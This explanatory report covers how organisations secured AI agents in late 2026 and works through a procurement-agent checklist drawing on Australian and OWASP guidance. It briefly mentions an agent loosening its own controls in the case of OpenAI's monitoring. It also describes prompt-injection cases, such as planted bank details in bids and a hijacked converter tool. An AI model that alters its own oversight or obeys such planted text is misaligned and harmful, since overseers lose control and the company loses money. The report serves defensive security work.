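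The size of the loss is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous agents are. The loss does show why a company has to watch its own AI tools as well as outsiders. If an attacker takes over a tool, narrow permissions limit the damage, alerts on the tool's behaviour give staff a chance to notice, and a separate credential lets them cut it off without shutting down anything else.

### Australia's advice on harnesses

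The Australian Signals Directorate spent much of the second half of 2026 advising organisations on the harness, where many of these controls run. Digital Policy Alert dates the directorate's first publication on the harness to 13 July, two days after the attack on Hugging Face began and before OpenAI disclosed it.

That update was mainly about cyber defence. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) argued that a good harness can matter as much as the model, and that one built around mid-range models can match the most advanced models at finding security flaws. Attackers can use the same harnesses. The directorate consulted Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all offer the kind of product it describes. If the directorate is right, an agent may become much more capable after a harness update even though its model hasn't changed. Staff should therefore test the agent again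 after each update, and log the harness's version with every action.

After the break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate put more emphasis on control. Its notice of 24 July recommends live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt agents during a task. The directorate also asks organisations to be able to review and, where necessary, reverse what agents do. On 11 September it published *Agentic AI harnesses*, which covers how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk, and what organisations can do about it. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that the directorate was urging controls in the harness. David C at the UK's cyber centre also takes the view that safeguards have to be outside the model.

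The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* followed on 12 November. It covers the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI, in which agents can run code or use networks and some of the model's safeguards may be off. The directorate warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. It wants operators to use credentials they can revoke quickly and test their emergency shutdown procedures in advance.

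The November guidance doesn't cover agents in production, so a company can't use it as the checklist for an invoice agent that is already paying suppliers. Its advice on shutdown is still useful. Staff could start a harmless copy of the agent with two sub-agents, order it to stop, and time how long each credential keeps working. This would show, without risking any money, whether a sub-agent could still reach the test bank, say, twenty minutes later.

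## Late 2026: the full checklist applied to one agent

By late 2026, a company checking an agent could use a ready-made checklist, two lists of risks, an engineering guide, a technical standard or a government's catalogue of controls. Much of their content overlaps, but they are written for different readers. None of them is enough to determine whether the procurement agent in the six agencies' scenario is safe to run, because that depends on how the company using it has set it up.

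### The lists now in use

*Zero Trust for AI Agents* (Valenzuela, 2026) is the closest to a ready-made checklist. SANS, a security training organisation, published it on 12 June to support one of its courses. The checklist's tiers run from an inventory of agents and least privilege, through zero trust architecture (which doesn't trust a request just because of where it comes from), to baselines of normal behaviour and incident plans. Tiers help a company that can't do everything at once. But before an agent spends any money, staff need to know how to stop it, so that part of the incident plan shouldn't wait for the last tier.

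The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) added many of the controls for agents in Australia's Information Security Manual, a control catalogue. The manual now recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity, keep a register and verify it regularly, restrict agents to only the tools they need, and log every tool call centrally.

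The update also tightened ISM-2113, an older control on human approval. The manual used to recommend that AI applications flag "organisationally defined risky actions" for approval, but now recommends that they require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. Under the old wording, a company could comply by defining hardly anything as risky. The new wording makes that harder, though someone still has to decide whether a £4,000 order is high-impact.

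OWASP also writes for the people who build agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance* describes the first version of the guide *Securing Agentic Applications*, from July 2025, as concrete technical recommendations for developers, machine-learning engineers and security staff. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced the donation of the newer Agent Control Standard, which would extend OWASP's guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement", meaning checks that software runs while the agent is working. An engineer can use both to build a check on payments, but a tester still has to find out whether the check works.

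### What changed in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications

OWASP released the third edition of its risk list for LLM applications in early August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the list covers a model used as a component inside an application. Once the model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems, the company also needs the separate Top 10 for agents from December 2025.

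A model that summarises three suppliers' bids for a buyer is a component. The procurement agent is an actor because it can also approve the order. Both lists apply to it, since it still summarises bids and can get them wrong. The division isn't strict, as excessive agency is on the component list even though it concerns tools and permissions. OWASP refers readers of that entry to the agents' list.

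A company that stops at the component list can miss many controls. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security testing firm Citadelo, gives a nine-point checklist based on the new edition. The checklist covers tools, human approval, spending caps and penetration tests, but has no item on registering the agent, giving it an identity, keeping logs or shutting it down.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026. OWASP kept the same three causes (too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy) and added little to the entry. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, concludes that a danger people had foreseen has now appeared in practice. Unbounded consumption, where a model runs up huge costs, rose further, from tenth to sixth.

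This was the first edition to use incident data. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that his team had gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for software to classify them. The incident data counts for 25% of the ranking and a vote among practitioners counts for 75%, because OWASP didn't want one unusual year of data to override the experts.

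Suppose a risk gets one score out of ten from voters and another from incident records, with the records weighted at a quarter. A risk with 10 from the voters and 0 from the records scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. A risk with 7 from the voters and 9 from the records also scores 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 9 = 7.5. The records can therefore raise the score of a risk that voters underrate, but can't easily lower the score of one that they all fear.

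Prompt injection is the clearest case, since it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident count alone, but the vote kept it first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count can't confirm it, because an attack that begins with a planted instruction and ends in a leak could just as well be recorded as a leak.

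Public vulnerability databases also mostly list flaws researchers have found in products. If a company gives its own agent too much access and the agent pays a fraudster, there may be no product flaw to report. The data probably undercounts failures like the procurement agent's, so excessive agency may belong higher than third place.

### Who the agent is and what it holds

The sixteen questions below combine the Australian controls, OWASP's advice and the six agencies' guidance. They are in order of dependency. For example, a finance system can't limit an agent it can't identify, and staff can't revoke credentials they don't know about.

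Applying the checklist to the agencies' procurement scenario requires some extra details. Suppose the agent serves twelve buyers and has six tools, for email, contracts, the supplier register, purchase orders, payments and converting documents. The document converter, which turns suppliers' files into plain text, is the tool that everyone considered low-risk and the attacker takes over. Each failing answer is an example of what a tester might find at such a company.

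| Question | Evidence | Failing answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the register describe the agent as it runs today? | The register entry beside the agent's live settings | The owner is "Procurement", and the entry omits the converter | Name one person as owner; add the converter or disconnect it |
| 2. Has the owner listed the worst things the agent could do? | A dated list, with amounts of money | "It speeds up approvals" | List them, such as paying a false supplier, altering a contract or leaking a bid |
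| 3. Does the agent act under its own identity? | The finance system's log of a test order | The log names the head of procurement | Give the agent its own account and change the head's password |
| 4. Are there lasting credentials within the agent's reach? | A search of its files, logs and prompt; the expiry dates of its tokens | The converter's settings file holds a two-year-old finance key that the test system also uses | Cancel the key; issue separate, short-lived credentials |

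The invoice agent's register entry includes the model's version and a retirement date, which the Australian manual does not call for. Even a full entry may be wrong, so the evidence for the first question is a comparison of the entry with the live settings.

The list of worst outcomes comes early because it determines how strict everything else has to be. This order is supported by a diagram in OWASP's 2026 list, which Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes as three rings, with the attacker's ways in on the outside, the weaknesses that make an attack worse in the middle, and the harm at the centre. Defenders work outwards from the centre, the reverse of an attacker's path, and begin by deciding which harm they can't accept.

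The search for credentials has to include the prompt. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders can discover a model's hidden instructions, and so to keep passwords and tokens out of them. OWASP also warns against relying on those instructions alone to control what the model may do. The procurement agent's £5,000 limit should fail the test if it exists only in the prompt.

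### What the agent can do

| Question | Evidence | Failing answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Does the agent need every function of every tool? | The functions each tool offers, beside the agent's tasks | The contract tool can edit and delete, but the agent only compares terms | Make contract access read-only and remove unused functions |
| 6. What could an attacker do with each tool? | A test version of the converter that looks for credentials and tries to make a payment | "It only converts files", yet the test version finds the finance key | Run the converter in a container with no credentials or network access; fix its version |
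| 7. Do the buyer's limits apply as well as the agent's? | A buyer with a £1,000 limit requests a £4,000 order | The order goes through | Require both names on each request and apply the lower limit |
| 8. Does the finance system check every request afresh? | Withdraw a permission during a task and time the effect | The agent still approves orders the next morning | Check each call at a policy decision point and shorten the tokens' lifetime |
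| 9. Can outside text change who gets paid? | Planted instructions in an email, a bid and a comment on the supplier website | The agent copies a new bank account from the bid | Take account numbers only from the supplier register, and stop the agent from editing it |
| 10. Does a person approve high-impact actions, and read the details first? | An attempt without approval; the record of past approvals | The prompt reads "Approve order 5512?", and buyers have accepted the last 400 | Ask less often; show the amount, the recipient and where each came from |
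| 11. Do the limits cover totals? | Fifty test orders of £4,900 in one day | All fifty go through, for £245,000 | Set daily caps on money, tool calls and model costs |
| 12. Do other agents check what this one sends them? | A false approval, sent to the invoice agent on a test system | The invoice agent pays because the order exists | Also require a delivery record that neither agent can edit |

The question about how an attacker could use each tool is central to this scenario because the staff had judged the converter by its harmless purpose, while the attacker cared about what it could reach. OWASP's entry on excessive agency lists a compromised tool among the possible triggers of damaging actions. Such a tool can mislead the agent with the text it returns even if it holds no credentials, so isolating the converter protects the finance key but doesn't make the converted text trustworthy.

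The published lists differ on whose permissions should apply. Citadelo tells companies to run tools "in the user's context, not the agent's". But if the head of procurement can approve £100,000, anyone who tricks an agent running in their context can too. The Australian manual recommends limiting the agent to actions that both the user's permissions and the agent's own authorisation for the task allow, which is the better rule here.

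Tests with outside text should include the comment box on the supplier website as well as the mailbox, because attackers often can't email the agent directly but may be able to write somewhere the company trusts. The 2026 edition's entry on prompt injection lists issue trackers, feedback forms and support tickets as examples.

A few refusals are weak evidence that the agent is safe. If a planted instruction works 5% of the time, 20 attempts will all fail about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and the tester may wrongly pass the agent. It is better to assume that the model obeys and check whether the payment can then happen. If the finance system takes account numbers only from the supplier register, whether the payment goes through no longer depends on the model. The Australian manual similarly recommends treating outside content as untrusted even after filtering, and preventing it from changing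 permissions or approval requirements.

The company also has to protect the supplier register from staff mistakes. A fraudster who can't get past the agent may phone an employee and ask for a change of bank details. Under another of the September controls, staff should verify the identity of whoever asked before changing bank details or making a payment. They can use a method agreed in advance or a separate trusted channel, such as a call to a number already on file.

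Caps on model costs and tool calls matter even when an agent transfers no money. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations, some of which the agent may retry repeatedly. He recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, timeouts, and circuit breakers that halt abnormal use.

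The last question in the table is easy to overlook because the invoice agent already checks that each invoice matches an order before paying it. But the procurement agent creates the orders, so an attacker who controls that agent can create an order for £4,900 of paper and send a matching invoice, which will pass the check. If the invoice agent also required a warehouse record showing that the paper had arrived, this attack would fail, because neither agent can write that record.

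### Whether staff would notice and could stop it

| Question | Evidence | Failing answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13. Can staff reconstruct an old order, including who asked for it? | Someone outside the team picks an order at random and tries, using logs the agent can't edit | The log gives the agent and the amount but no buyer | Record the buyer, the source of each detail and the rule that allowed the order |
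| 14. Would anyone notice misuse that passes every check? | Split one test invoice into four and wait | A week later, nobody has noticed | Add an alert for split orders; compare payments with deliveries every day |
| 15. Can staff stop the agent and everything it started? | A timed drill with a harmless copy | The agent stops in a minute, but the converter's key still works two days later | List every credential in the register, revoke them together and repeat the drill |
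| 16. What triggers the next review? | The record of the latest change to the model, prompt or tools | "The annual review is in March", though the model has changed twice since the last one | Repeat the affected tests after each change, and all of them every six months |

The six-month interval matches the Australian manual, which in September doubled the recommended frequency of penetration tests. The manual also recommends a test before any significant change goes live. For an agent, significant changes include a new model or any new tool, even a document converter.

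The company shouldn't rely on a supplier to tell it about a problem in time. Since 11 September, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. But *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the law governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. The converter's manufacturer might have to report a flaw in it, but nobody would have to report that the company had left a finance key beside it.

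### Where a small organisation should start

A firm with one agent and no security staff can't do all of this, but it can avoid much of the work by not letting the agent make payments. If the agent prepares orders and a person sends them, an attacker who controls the agent can still leak bids or write a misleading summary, but can't empty the bank account.

If the agent has to make payments, the firm should start with these steps, which mostly use settings it already has:

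1. Write one page with the owner, the tools and the worst outcomes.
2. Give the agent its own account, and remove any password or key that belongs to a person.
3. Disconnect tools it doesn't need and make the rest read-only where possible.
4. Ask the bank to restrict payees and set a daily total.
5. Have a person approve each new supplier and each change of bank details.
6. Practise turning the agent off and cancelling its access.

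This changes the order of the full list, which puts the shutdown drill near the end because it depends on many other items. With one agent and three credentials, the drill is simple enough to do in the first week. Token exchange, a policy decision point and behavioural baselines can wait.

The bank's limit is especially important because it works even when nobody is monitoring payments. If the daily cap is C and a fraud can run for D days before someone notices, the firm can lose at most C × D. A firm with a £2,000 cap that checks its payments once a week could lose up to £14,000. A firm that checks every day could set a £14,000 cap and face the same maximum loss. Small firms often can't spare anyone to check daily, but they can usually operate with a low cap.

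### Paperwork and tests

Critics often complain that checklists reward paperwork. A team can write an approval policy, attach it as evidence and pass, while the agent goes on paying suppliers without asking anyone. Scores make this worse because a high score can hide a serious failure. One commenter on NIST's August post described a product as "remarkably NIST compliant (46/47 right now)", without mentioning which requirement it missed. The procurement agent could pass 15 of the 16 questions and still let a stranger's bid determine which bank account it pays.

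The best reply is to choose evidence that can't come from paperwork. Answering most of the questions above means attempting something forbidden, such as placing the £4,000 order, and seeing whether it goes through. Teams can prepare for a test they know is coming, so someone outside the team should vary the amounts and methods. A company should treat a failure on payments as a reason to suspend payments, however good the total score is.

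Another commenter argued that shared passwords and permanent keys spread because they were the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon", and that guidance won't change this. The commenter's company sells an alternative, but the explanation is plausible. A company can act on it by giving developers a template that starts each new agent with its own account, read-only tools and logging. Most agents would then pass the early questions without anyone filling in a form, and testers could concentrate on the exceptions.

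### Reviews that go out of date

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, raises a different objection in ReversingLabs' article. A reviewer can inspect and approve conventional software because it stays the same from one run to the next, but an agent produces its behaviour anew each time, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He fears that the industry will respond by adding ever more gates and approval steps, when it needs better feedback so that systems notice failures quickly, find the cause and adapt.

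He is right that a review can't approve everything an agent will do, but it can examine the limits on the agent, which apply even to behaviour nobody has foreseen. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, makes this argument in the same article, saying that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. If the finance system refuses payments to unknown accounts, it refuses them whatever reasoning led the agent to try.

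But limits change too. If somebody alters the procurement agent's model, prompt, tools or permissions every three weeks, eight or nine changes will take effect between two half-yearly reviews, and any of them could reconnect the tool that the last review removed. The final question therefore covers what triggers a review as well as its date. Software can automatically repeat many of the tests after each change, including the attempts to exceed a limit or pay an unknown account.

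Maccherone's argument for feedback is strongest for misuse that stays within the limits, such as split orders, because only monitoring will help there. He also claims that the cure for excessive agency is "more agency", so that systems can repair themselves. That is much harder to accept for security controls, because an agent that can repair its own controls can also loosen them, as happened with OpenAI's monitoring.

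### Identity and authority

An agent can pass every question about identity and still do something that nobody authorised, as David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argued in "Identity Is Not Authority", a response to NIST's post. Even after a system has identified an agent and granted it access, Forbes would have the system check the authority for each consequential act beforehand and refuse to proceed if it can't find it.

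Suppose the procurement agent orders £4,900 of paper that nobody needs. The order can still be within both the buyer's and the agent's limits. To catch the mistake, the finance system needs a description of the task from someone other than the agent.

Long before agents, purchasing departments used requisitions to show that a person wanted a purchase. An employee fills in a requisition, a budget holder approves it, and only then does anyone place an order. If the finance system requires each order to match an approved requisition that the agent can't create or edit, the requisition provides the same evidence for the agent's orders. The system rejects any order without one, as Forbes recommends.

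The remedy works less well for open-ended jobs. A manager may tell the agent to keep the stationery cupboard stocked so that nobody has to write a requisition for every box of pens. The manager has then authorised a kind of purchase without approving any particular one, so a check has no specific decision to compare an order with. The company can set a monthly budget, a list of products and a maximum quantity for each, and accept that the agent may sometimes buy more than the office needs. It shouldn't give the same freedom to an agent that negotiates contracts.

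### Whether adopting a list reduces incidents

No study appears to have measured whether organisations that adopt any of these lists have fewer incidents with their agents. The SANS checklist is less than six months old, and the Australian controls are about three months old. OWASP used 6,639 classified incidents to help rank the risks, but the data don't compare organisations that followed its advice with those that didn't.

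Comparing incident counts before and after would be misleading, because several of the controls make incidents easier to notice. Suppose a company has 20 incidents a year and notices a quarter of them, so it records 5. It adopts the full checklist, which halves the true number to 10, but with better logs it now notices 80% of them, so it records 8, which is 60% more than before.

Comparing adopters with other companies has the opposite problem. Companies that adopt a checklist early are probably more careful and would have fewer incidents anyway. In a fairer test, a large organisation would introduce the checklist in randomly chosen departments first, then run the same harmless attacks against agents in every department. Researchers could measure how many attacks succeeded, how much money each could have moved and how long staff took to stop it, without relying on what each department noticed.
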